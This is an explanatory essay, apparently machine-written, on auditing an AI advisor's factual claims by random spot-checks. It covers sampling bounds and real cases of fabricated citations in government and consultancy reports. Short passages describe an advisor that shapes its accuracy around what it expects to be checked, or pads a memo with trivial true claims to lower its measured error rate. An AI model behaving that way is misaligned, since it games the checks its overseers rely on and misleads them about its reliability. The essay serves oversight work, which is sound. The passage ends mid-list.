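# Random spot-checking as a statistical audit of an AI advisor's reliability

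## Why a leader would check an AI advisor's claims by random sample

Random spot-checking means picking some items from a set by chance and verifying them to learn about the whole set. Factory inspectors do this with shipments of parts, and financial auditors with ledgers. It also suits written advice from an AI system. A memo that recommends a course of action rests on many factual statements, and a reader who cannot judge the recommendation can still look up some of those statements.

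Leaders already consult AI systems. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini to support his side in a dispute over who should attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). In the United States, Donald Trump reportedly asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok answered that Maduro was an unpopular dictator and that Venezuelans might welcome his capture, according to InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico and Time. Opinion polls could have tested whether Maduro was unpopular, but nobody could have tested in advance how Venezuelans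 would react to his capture. Democratic lawmakers have since warned that chatbot answers on foreign policy could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

### A memo nobody can judge

Suppose a government's only rail line into a northern province fails in October. Its AI advisor, a system that gives recommendations along with the claims supporting them, writes a memo on how to get fuel to the province through the winter. The advisor recommends using a small northern port instead of the mountain road. The memo contains 300 claims, each a single statement that is either true or false. Of these, 200 are checkable, meaning that someone could verify any one of them without the advisor's help, in the time available and at acceptable cost. They concern berths, bridge load limits and last winter's consumption. The other 100 can't be checked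 in this way, such as what a foreign supplier will do if prices rise. The advisor reached its conclusion by comparing thousands of delivery schedules, and no one on the staff can tell whether the port is really better than the road. The staff have time to verify 30 claims.

An AI advisor good enough to be worth consulting may well give advice whose reasoning its readers can't follow. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the more creative an AI system's military strategy is, the less a commander will understand it, and that an explanation generated afterwards may bear little resemblance to the computation behind the plan. If they are right, asking the advisor to justify itself is of limited use, but a leader can still have its factual claims checked. Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that anyone can look up the sources that a chatbot or a person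 mentions, but someone has to set aside resources to do it. Here, the leader has enough resources to check 30 claims.

### Splitting the memo into claims

Before anyone can draw a sample, the memo has to be turned into a numbered list of claims. Researchers who measure the accuracy of AI-written text usually give this job to a second language model. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) tells the model to pick out the sentences, or parts of sentences, that assert something checkable about the world, then break them into atomic facts without judging whether they are true. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as a minimal fact that a reader can verify and can understand without the surrounding text, but acknowledges that this definition is contentious. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) adds that the original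 text must entail every claim on the list and that the list must cover everything verifiable. It also notes that some sentences have two readings that the context does not settle.

Suppose the memo contains this sentence: "The northern port, a modern facility with four deep-water berths, can unload 9,000 tonnes of fuel a day and should be the first choice." It has two checkable claims, the number of deep-water berths and the daily unloading capacity. "Modern" is too vague to check, and the last clause is the memo's recommendation.

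The error rate is the share of claims in a population that are false, and it depends on how the staff split the memo into claims. The population is the full list that the staff sample from and want to draw a conclusion about, here the 200 checkable claims. Suppose ten of the 200 are false and the memo has 50 sentences with four claims each. If the staff count each claim separately, the error rate is 5%. If they count whole sentences, and treat a sentence as false when any part of it is false, the rate is 20% when each error is in a different sentence and 6% when all ten are in three sentences.

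Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, used seven methods to split biographies of 500 people, written by twelve language models, into claims. The methods averaged between 20.2 and 43.5 claims per biography, and the share of claims that a reference source supported ran from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest share came from a method built on a grammatical parser, which produced claims the text had never made ("The bachelor possessed a master's degree"). Across the other six, the number of claims still varied by a factor of two, but the supported share stayed between 33.0% and 35.3%. How finely the text is split may therefore affect the rate less than the arithmetic above suggests, at least for text with errors scattered throughout, but a bad splitter affects it a lot.

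Splitting the same answer into claims twice can also produce different lists. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran one extraction tool twice over the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. If the list can change after the draw, it is unclear what the 30 claims were sampled from. The staff therefore need to commit to a list that cannot change once they have drawn the sample. They should also do the splitting themselves. About two fifths of the long answers in the same study contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the question, and removing irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points. An advisor that padded the fuel memo with 100 true but trivial claims would cut its error rate from 5% to 3.3% without correcting any errors.

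The verdict on each claim can also be unreliable. Two of the researchers in that study independently labelled the same 300 claims and agreed on 78% of them; both thought that 24 were not claims. A true statement got the same label as a false one if no source was found for it. Auditors use the term "nonsampling risk" for the danger of reaching a wrong conclusion because of faults like these or because a checker misses an error. A larger sample does not reduce this risk.

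### Three uses of a spot-check

To estimate how reliable this memo is, the staff can check a random sample of 30 of its 200 claims. If 3 are false, the natural estimate for the whole list is 10%, or about 20 false claims. If none are false, the list may still contain errors, but the staff can state an upper bound, which is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, usually 95%. At that confidence, the bound here is 17 false claims, or 8.5%.

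Or they might want to decide whether to accept the memo at all. For that they need to set a tolerable error rate, the highest they would accept, before they start checking, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever rate they find. The rate should depend on the stakes. United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol*, whose readers include heads of state, suggests asking how quickly anyone would detect an error and how much damage it could do before then. For example, a wrong berth count might not be noticed until the first tanker arrives in November, when the province's tanks are half empty.

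An acceptance rule can also cause mistakes. Suppose the staff send the memo back if they find any errors in a random sample of 30 claims. If only two of the memo's 200 claims were false, they would still send it back in 28% of samples, even if the leader would have accepted two errors. This is sampling risk, the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion than checking every claim would.

A leader can also accept an adviser's claim in part. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a decision-maker who receives a recommendation from an informed adviser. The adviser reports truthfully with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. The decision-maker does best in the worst case by taking the adviser's stated beliefs at face value inside a "trust region" and moving any more extreme belief to the region's edge. A leader following this rule might treat "95% likely that the port stays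 open" as 80%. However, the model takes the probability of truthful reporting as given, and a rate of false claims is at best indirect evidence of it.

The third use takes effect before the advisor writes the memo. An adaptive advisor is one whose claims depend, by intent or as a result of training, on what it expects the staff to check. The prospect of a check may make such an advisor more accurate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) relies on this effect in a related problem, where customers verify that a provider ran an AI model's computations without tampering. Any block of the computation may be selected for checking, so a provider that alters one risks detection. In the fuel memo, a random sample of 30 claims would catch at least one of ten false claims 81% of the time, but it would catch a lone false claim only 15% of the time. The effect also requires that being caught has consequences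 for the advisor, such as replacement or a correction in training. The threat of a check does not remove mistakes that the advisor cannot avoid.

These uses have different requirements, even with the same 30 checks. An estimate requires a careful count, and an acceptance rule requires a threshold chosen in advance. Deterrence requires neither, but it fails if the advisor can predict which claims the staff will check.

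### Random and targeted checks

Most people who check AI output do not choose what to check at random. In *AI Output*, an auditor's account of her own practice, Hom (2026) decides how much to check based on the stakes, then focuses on where language models tend to fail. She opens the cited sources, asks the system what it assumed, and verifies any number that will enter a decision. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, describes reviewers who start with the output for which the tool reports the least confidence. They cannot prioritize this way when a tool doesn't report its confidence.

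Checking suspicious-looking claims is a good way to find errors, but it shows little about the claims left unchecked. Suppose the staff check the 30 oddest-looking claims in a 200-claim memo and find six errors. If their suspicion caught every error, the remaining 170 claims are clean. If it was no better than chance, about 34 of those claims are false. The staff cannot tell which is the case from the six errors, and checking more claims chosen the same way may not help. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million responses to its presidential poll and still predicted the wrong winner, because it took names from lists that leaned heavily Republican.

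A random draw avoids this. The staff number the claims from 1 to 200 and use a random number generator to pick 30 different numbers, with every possible set of 30 equally likely. Each claim has a 15% chance of selection, however plausible it looks and however tedious it is to check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research finding that people rely on an AI system more when its output takes more effort to check, so staff who chose the claims themselves would probably skip the ones that take an afternoon. If they draw such a claim and swap it for an easier one, the sample is no longer random.

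A random sample is a poor check on a decisive claim, one whose falsity alone would overturn the recommendation. For example, a fuel plan may depend entirely on the port's channel being deep enough for tankers. A random sample has an 85% chance of missing that claim, and its falsity would barely change the overall error rate. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a language model answer 6,733 questions at paragraph length and then falsify the most important piece of information in each answer, for instance by making the Apache leader Geronimo a Sioux. The standard accuracy score stayed fairly high, falling only from 82.6% to 76.6% on questions with one right answer and from 83.6% to 78.8% on open-ended questions.

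The staff could sensibly verify the five claims on which the plan seems to depend, then check 25 drawn at random from the other 195. They should keep the two sets of results separate and use the random sample to draw conclusions only about those 195. People who cannot judge the plan's conclusion may not know which claims are decisive, but they can still draw a random sample because it doesn't require that knowledge.

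### True premises and a sound conclusion

Even if the staff checked all 200 checkable claims and found every one true, the port might still be the wrong choice. The 100 uncheckable claims would be as uncertain as before, because they were never in the population being sampled. The reasoning from the claims to the recommendation could be faulty, or the memo could have left something out, such as the fact that the harbour freezes in January.

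Accuracy scores barely change when an answer leaves out important information. In the same experiment with altered answers, Wanner and colleagues tested answers with the most important piece of information deleted instead of falsified, and the score on open-ended questions stayed at 83.6%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore separates factual precision (how far evidence supports the claims in an answer) from factual recall (how far the answer covers the facts that matter to the question). Checking claims from the memo, at random or otherwise, measures only precision.

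A one-sided selection of true facts can favour the leader's opinion as easily as the advisor's. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. The lawmaker Na Kyung-won raised a similar concern in the South Korean dispute. According to The Korea Times, she accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response, and said that Gemini had also warned of a threat to the investigative agencies' political neutrality. Both answers could have contained only true statements.

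An advisor that is careful with its facts may be careful with its logic too, but tools can be very uneven. *The Checking Problem* reports that one model had an accuracy of 92.7% across all the tasks tested and 31.9% on reconciling accounts. A clean record on berths and bridges is therefore weak evidence that the advisor's comparison of thousands of delivery schedules is correct.

Checking the facts in a memo does not test its conclusion. To do that, Hill and Blair propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AI systems, letting a recommendation through when they agree and calling in a human when they disagree. They model this on artillery crews, who fire only when separately calculated firing solutions match. The method is untested, and systems trained on similar data could all make the same mistake.

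### What the unchecked claims depend on

If competent checkers verify 30 claims drawn at random from a fixed list of 200, a leader can use the results to estimate the factual accuracy of the other 170. The sample size limits how precise that estimate can be. The checks don't support the same inference about the 100 claims that were never on the list.

An AI advisor may be trained on the corrections its readers send back, so it can change in response to checks, unlike the bolts and similar objects for which sampling statistics were developed. If the staff have checked only the numbers in the last twenty memos, the advisor's numbers may now be excellent while its descriptions of foreign contracts are no better than before. Checking only the numbers again would make the current memo look more reliable than it is, but a random sample of all its claims would still give a fair picture.

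## Error rates found when AI-written documents were checked

Error rates in published checks of AI-assisted documents vary too widely to tell a leader how many errors to expect in an advisor's memo. In one consultancy report, the checkers accepted only 5 of 45 citations as accurate. In biomedical journals, another team found that about one in every 24,000 references was invented. Much of this gap comes from how the checkers chose their documents and what they counted as an error. Most of them also checked citations rather than claims, and a true claim can have a wrong citation.

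### Government reports

In October and November 2025, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports on cyber threats. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, thought many passages sounded inconclusive, so they clicked on the links to the cited sources and found many of them dead. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, the magazine Der Spiegel put the number of wrong footnotes in one report at 26 out of 492, or 5.3%. Some of the dead links looked invented, though others may have died because a website moved the page. One supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that Russian hacker group Midnight Blizzard.

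ENISA admitted to "human errors" and said it had used AI for minor editorial revisions. The log at the back of the October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), records edits to the references in December 2025 and January 2026. One of the German researchers said that a single click would have been enough to notice the problem. That is true only if the click was on one of the 26 faulty footnotes, but someone who checked 30 footnotes at random would have had an 81% chance of finding at least one of them.

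South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, with 67 references. Two weeks later the news site News24 reported that at least six of them were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. Editors of some of the cited journals confirmed that they had never published the articles. iAfrica credits the count to a letter that Article One, a civil rights group, sent to the minister, Solly Malatsi, the day before News24's report. Six out of 67 is 9%, but this is a minimum because, as The Next Web notes, the six are only the ones that someone caught. Malatsi withdrew the draft and called unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation".

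Some of the best-known cases have no error rate because the press accounts give no count. Deloitte, a consulting firm, wrote a 237-page report on welfare for the Australian government. A researcher found that it cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool, and it repaid part of its fee. In Canada, a local news outlet called the Independent found made-up papers in Deloitte's 526-page report on health staffing for Newfoundland and Labrador, some credited to real researchers who said they had never worked together (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI to support "a small number of research citations".

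The Trump administration's 2025 report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. The Washington Post found a marker typical of citations generated by OpenAI's tools in dozens of the report's footnotes (George, 2026, *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*). The marker suggests that an OpenAI tool generated the citation, but the cited study may still be real.

### A count that depends on the definition

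GPTZero, which sells tools that detect AI-written text and false citations, reported a much higher error rate. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 citations in an October 2025 report by KPMG, another consulting firm, on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero judged that five citations accurately pointed to real sources, 28 probably matched a real source but had a paraphrased title or some other wrong detail, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. The Financial Times verified the findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that how much of the report AI produced remains unconfirmed.

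If any altered citation is an error, the error rate is 40 out of 45, or 89%. If only an untraceable source is an error, it is 12 out of 45, or 27%. GPTZero could have been stricter, since three of the five citations it counted as accurate had a wrong year or author. Consulting firms usually cite only a title, a publisher and a year, so a loosely worded title leaves a checker with little else to go on. GPTZero argues that the pattern points to AI because people don't consistently paraphrase titles or mistake a topic for an author. That may be right, but an altered citation does much less harm if the reader can still find the source.

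### Why publicised cases overstate typical rates

GPTZero found the KPMG report through an automated search for reports with false citations. The German researchers checked ENISA's links because the text had already made them suspicious. Journalists rarely write about government reports whose references are all correct. The documents with published error counts are therefore likely to be among the worst.

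Suppose governments commission 1,000 AI-assisted reports of equal length. In 950 of them every citation is correct, and in the other 50, 10% of the citations are wrong. If only reports with errors make the news, every report in the news has an error rate of 10%, while the overall rate is 0.5%.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked references in 2.47 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from an open-access collection of biomedical research. They did not select papers that already looked suspicious. Their software compared every reference that had a PubMed identifier, a catalogue number for biomedical articles, with the catalogue's record for that number. A language model then screened out mismatches that were probably formatting slips, such as a shortened title. The team searched four databases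 for the remaining references and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases contained it.

Of the 97.1 million references checked, 4,046 were fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

These figures also show how much selection can distort an error rate. The 2,810 affected papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each. If they had as many checkable references as the other papers, about 39, roughly 3.7% of their references were fabricated. Someone who heard only about the affected papers would estimate a rate almost 900 times that of the whole collection.

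The Lancet figures are too low to serve as an error rate for AI because the audit included papers written without AI, and authors could remove bad references before publication. The audit also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the software could find it only if the reference carried a number that belonged to another paper or to none. Three reviewers checked a sample of the software's results and found that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but nobody estimated how many fabricated references it missed.

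The audit also could not establish the cause. Practical Neurology lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes besides AI. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the sharpest increase came in mid-2024, which the researchers note coincided with the rise of AI writing tools.

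A rough calculation can correct for the papers written without AI. George cites an estimate that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. If the share was the same for 2025 papers, and all the fabricated references were in the AI-assisted ones, then about one in 62 AI-assisted papers had a fabricated reference. Those papers had still passed through authors, reviewers and editors. A memo may reach a leader straight from the advisor, so experiments on unedited AI output are a closer comparison.

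### Well-known and obscure topics

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They requested two reviews each on major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have studied depression far more than the other two. More than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating.

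The researchers searched several databases for all 176 citations and, when that failed, looked through the relevant journal issue. They called a citation fabricated if they could find no real publication that closely matched its title and authors. GPT-4o had fabricated 35 citations, or 20%. The rate was 6% for depression (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). The researchers suggest the rates may differ because a model's training data contains less material on obscure topics.

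Fabrication rates were not consistently higher for narrower questions. For binge eating, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of the citations in a review of digital treatments and 17% in a general overview. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rates were 24% and 32% respectively. Each rate comes from a single text, and GPT-4o might have produced different citations if asked again. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of review. However, the statistical test for that gap treats the citations as independent, although they came from only six texts.

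If the pattern holds for other subjects, the fuel memo's claims about a small northern port are probably less reliable than its claims about the world oil market. Seven of its ten false claims might be among the 50 about the port, and three among the other 150. The overall error rate would then be 5%, but 14% of the claims about the port would be false, and the plan depends on the port. George adds that obscure technical subjects are also the hardest to verify independently, so the claims the staff cannot check may be false more often than those they can.

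### Settled and changing facts

One of the largest tests of AI answers about current affairs is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included citing no source or citing one that did not support the answer. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%. The broadcasters have an interest in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their content.

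These are rates for whole answers, which contain many claims. If each answer had ten claims and errors occurred independently, a false claim rate of 2.2% would put an error in 20% of the answers. A leader who read the 20% as the share of false claims would be far too pessimistic.

The rate of significant problems varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found such problems in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate was also high for a question with a simple numerical answer, how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%). EBU attributes failures like this to fast-moving stories whose details keep changing. In the fuel memo, last winter's consumption is settled, but the number of tankers available for charter may have changed since the advisor last found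 a figure for it.

Small details can also go wrong more often than the main facts. Among the 141 real citations in the mental health experiment, GPT-4o got the list of authors wrong in 15%. Of the DOIs it gave (codes that identify articles online), 38% were wrong. Counting any such mistake as an error raises GPT-4o's error rate from 20% to 56%.

### Differences between models

In the broadcasters' study, 76% of Gemini's answers had a significant problem, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of the difference came from sourcing, where Gemini's rate was 72% and no other assistant's was above 24%. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in its earlier study.

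Progress on invented citations is harder to judge. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked two earlier OpenAI models for short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The 20% rate for GPT-4o two years later is not directly comparable because the topics were different. Topics and prompts can affect these rates a great deal. Another study, which Linardon and colleagues cite, found rates of only 23% to 27% for GPT-3.5.

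All of these experiments used models that were available by mid-2025, and newer ones have come out since. An advisor that searches for sources should invent fewer of them than one that cites from memory, and George describes search as the design choice most associated with lower fabrication. But search does not ensure that the source supports the claim. In one answer to Radio France, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to another news organisation's video, which contained none of the information in the answer. A leader who wants to know a current advisor's error rate on a particular subject will probably have to measure it.

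### Wrong footnotes and false claims

GPTZero's investigators also judged whether the 33 sources they could trace in the KPMG report supported the statements that cited them. The following table tallies their verdicts.

| Citation | Source supports the statement | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The numbers are small, but some accurately cited sources clearly did not support the statements they were cited for. For instance, KPMG cited a real article about how the bank UBS uses a Microsoft AI platform, but the article does not describe the AI agents KPMG was writing about. The statement could still be true, because UBS might use such agents without the article mentioning them. Conversely, 11 statements had garbled citations but were fully supported by their sources.

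A false claim may also have no footnote. Elsewhere in the report, KPMG wrote that Emirates has a mobile chatbot called Sara that can change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot and cannot change bookings. Checking all 45 citations would not have found this error. Similarly, checking the footnotes in ENISA's October report would not test its claim that about 60% of intrusions are due to phishing, because that figure is based on the agency's own collection of incidents.

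In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz explained that invented citations often arise when an author writes down a fact and then asks an AI tool for a source. The fact may well be right, but the invented citation gives the reader no evidence for it. In both Australia and Canada, Deloitte corrected the citations and maintained that its findings stood. That is easier to accept when the findings didn't depend on the citation than for the Canadian report's cost-effectiveness analyses, which drew conclusions from papers that did not exist. African Insider reported that South Africa's communications department also said at first that the bad references did not affect the substance of its policy. Malatsi then withdrew the policy because the references had damaged its credibility, but neither response settled whether the policy's claims were true.

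Checking that a link opens is an even weaker test. In the mental health experiment, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its fabricated citations, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a checker has to read the page. Even a real source that says what the advisor claims can be wrong. According to GPTZero, chatbots now cite the KPMG report in their answers, and anyone who follows one of those citations will find a genuine document from a well-known firm.

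The staff checking the fuel memo should therefore record separately whether each claim is true and whether its source supports it. If the memo cites a nonexistent port authority report for the number of deep-water berths, they can still ask the harbour master for the number. If the memo's number is right, the claim does not count towards the error rate, but the staff have still learned something about how the advisor handles sources.

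## What a random sample shows about the unchecked claims

Suppose the staff draw 30 of the fuel memo's 200 checkable claims at random and find that all 30 are true. To find the upper bound on the number of false claims in the memo, they can calculate how often a random sample of 30 would contain no false claims if the memo had 5, 20 or 50 of them. They can then rule out any number that would almost never produce such a sample.

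### When every sampled claim is true

If one claim in the memo is false, the sample misses it with probability 170/200, or 85%, because 170 claims stay unchecked. If two are false, the sample has to miss both. Once the first is among the unchecked claims, the second is one of the other 199, of which 169 are unchecked, so the probability is 170/200 × 169/199, or 72%. Every further false claim adds another fraction of this kind. In general, if M of N claims are false and the staff check n of them, the probability of finding no errors is

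C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is a case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a fixed list without putting anything back.

With ten false claims in the memo, the probability of a clean sample is 19%. With 17 it is 5.6%, and with 18 it is 4.6%. The 95% upper bound is the largest number of false claims that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time, so it is 17, or 8.5% of the list, as stated earlier. All 17 would have to be among the 170 unchecked claims, so up to 10% of those may be false.

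The 95% means that, whatever the true number of false claims, at most 5% of random draws give a bound that is too low. The chance that this memo has 17 false claims or fewer can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how accurate the advisor usually is. If every memo from this advisor had 20 false claims, only 3% of samples would contain no false claims, but the bound of 17 would be wrong for all of those samples.

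A simpler formula works for a long list. Each check then finds a false claim with nearly the same probability p, the error rate, so the probability that n checks all come up clean is about (1 − p)^n. This is the binomial approximation. Setting it equal to 5% gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the error rate, which is 9.5% for 30 checks. The "rule of three" simplifies the bound to about 3/n, or 10% for 30 checks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Both shortcuts err on the cautious side here. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) point out in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that the binomial bound after a clean sample is never too low for a fixed list.

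The same arithmetic applies to the ENISA report, in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. A reader who checked 20 footnotes at random would have missed all 26 about a third of the time. The reader would have needed to check 53 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

### Sample size and population size

A longer document doesn't need a proportionally larger sample, because the chance that a random check hits a false claim depends on the share of claims that are false. The table below gives the exact upper bound after 30 clean checks for lists of different lengths.

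| Claims in the list | Most false claims still compatible | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 17 | 8.5% |
| 2,000 | 188 | 9.4% |
| 20,000 | 1,899 | 9.5% |

If ENISA's report had been a hundred times longer, with 2,600 bad footnotes out of 49,200, the reader would have needed 56 checks instead of 53. A short list helps only when the sample covers a large part of it. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) shows for a related bound that the gain is negligible when the sample is no larger than about the square root of the population. For the fuel memo, that limit is about 14 claims.

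Checking more claims makes a much bigger difference. Sixty clean checks lower the memo's bound from 17 false claims to 8, and 100 lower it to 4. For long lists, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate how many clean checks it takes to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than a given level:

| Error rate to be ruled out above | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
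| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Ruling out an error rate half as high takes roughly twice as many checks, so small samples can't show that errors are very rare. The staff would have to check 126 of the memo's 200 claims, and find them all true, to show that no more than two are false. To show that none is false, they would have to check 190.

A cleverer procedure would not need many fewer checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari study documents that a search filter has set aside, some of which may be relevant, but the same mathematics applies to false claims in a memo. They prove a minimum number of checks for any valid method, including one that uses the results so far to pick each item. If a method wrongly certified a memo as error-free at most 5% of the time and recognised an error-free memo at least 95% of the time, it would have to check at least 180 of the fuel memo's claims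 on average when that memo had no errors.

Checks confined to one part of a population provably set no limit on errors in the rest. Even if the staff verified every number in the memo, all of its claims about foreign contracts could still be false.

A leader who relies on many memos needs even larger samples, because when each memo's error bound is set at 95% confidence, about one bound in twenty may be wrong. To be 95% confident that ten long memos all have error rates of 10% or less, the staff would need 51 clean checks per memo instead of 29.

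### When the sample contains errors

If the staff find errors, the upper bound follows from the same reasoning. It is the highest number of false claims that would still produce that few errors, or fewer, at least 5% of the time. The binomial version is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. For 30 checks:

| Errors found | Estimate for the 200 claims | Exact upper bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
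|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 (8.5%) | 9.5% |
| 1 | 7 | 28 (14%) | 14.9% |
| 2 | 13 | 37 (18.5%) | 19.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 45 (22.5%) | 23.9% |

One error in the sample raises the bound from 17 to 28. If the leader's tolerable error rate were 10%, a clean sample would show that the memo met it. With one error, the sample would be too small to show whether the memo met it, even though the best estimate of the error rate would be only 3.3%.

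The same method also gives a lower bound, which is 7 false claims when the sample contains three errors. The memo could therefore have anywhere from 7 to 45 false claims, with at most a 5% risk of error at each end. Correcting the three errors leaves the 170 unchecked claims as they were, and up to 42 of those may be false.

A sample of the whole memo also gives much weaker evidence about any one part of it. Suppose 50 of the 200 claims concern the northern port, and seven of the 30 sampled claims are among them. Those seven are a random sample of the port claims. If all seven are true, as many as 16 of the 50, or 32%, could still be false. Staff who know in advance that the plan depends on the port should draw a separate sample from the port claims. They should not pick out a part because its results look good, since some part of almost any memo will look good by luck.

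### Errors that come in clusters

False claims often share a cause, such as an out-of-date document that the advisor used for several claims. The bound of 17 still holds in that case, because every set of 30 claims is equally likely to be drawn. A random sample of 30 is just as likely to miss all of ten errors when they are in one paragraph as when they are on ten different pages.

Errors that cluster by document are easier to miss when the staff also sample by document to save time. Suppose the 200 claims come from 40 source documents, five from each. Fetching a document takes an hour and checking a claim against it takes a minute, so the staff pick six documents at random and check all five claims from each. They have again checked 30 claims and found no errors. But if an outdated document makes all five of its claims false, the staff have in effect made only six checks. Fourteen of the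 40 documents could be outdated, which would make 70 of the memo's claims false, or 35%.

Claims from the same document are usually only partly alike. A standard approximation divides the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims checked per document and ρ measures how strongly errors in the same document are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all or nothing). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.25, the 30 checks are equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the binomial bound rises from 9.5% to 18%. A clean sample gives no information about ρ because it has no errors to compare. If the staff have no earlier memos from which to estimate ρ, the safe choice is to count documents instead of claims.

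Researchers with larger samples can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) analyses 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of only 82 scientific papers. To measure the uncertainty, the study draws 82 papers at random from the 82, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results reflects the differences between papers, which an analysis that treated the pairs as independent would have missed.

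The same problem arises when a leader wants to judge the advisor and not just one memo. Thirty clean checks in one memo set a limit on the errors in that memo. But claims in a memo share a subject, a date and a set of sources, so those checks count as little more than one observation of how the advisor performs across memos. The leader would learn more about the advisor, but almost nothing about any particular memo, by checking one claim in each of 30 randomly chosen memos.

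### Stopping when the results look good

All of these bounds assume that the staff decide how many claims to check without looking at the results. In practice they may check a few claims, look at the results, and stop when they are satisfied, which makes the bounds unreliable.

Suppose a dossier has several thousand claims, exactly 10% of them false, and the staff want to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. By the binomial formula, 29 checks with no errors would be enough. If they find an error, they keep checking, because one error in 46 checks, two in 61 or three in 76 would also be enough. Each of these results, taken alone, has just under a 5% chance of occurring in this dossier. But the staff stop at the first one that occurs, and the chance that at least one does is about 10%. They would therefore wrongly pass the dossier about twice as often as the stated confidence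 implies, and more stopping points would raise that chance further.

The simplest remedy is to choose the sample size in advance and stick to it. If the staff want the freedom to stop at any time, they can use the "confidence sequence" developed by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, a series of bounds, one after each check, that are all correct together with 95% probability. It works as follows:

1. Before checking anything, the staff give every possible number of false claims, from 0 to 200, a starting weight. The weights add up to 1.
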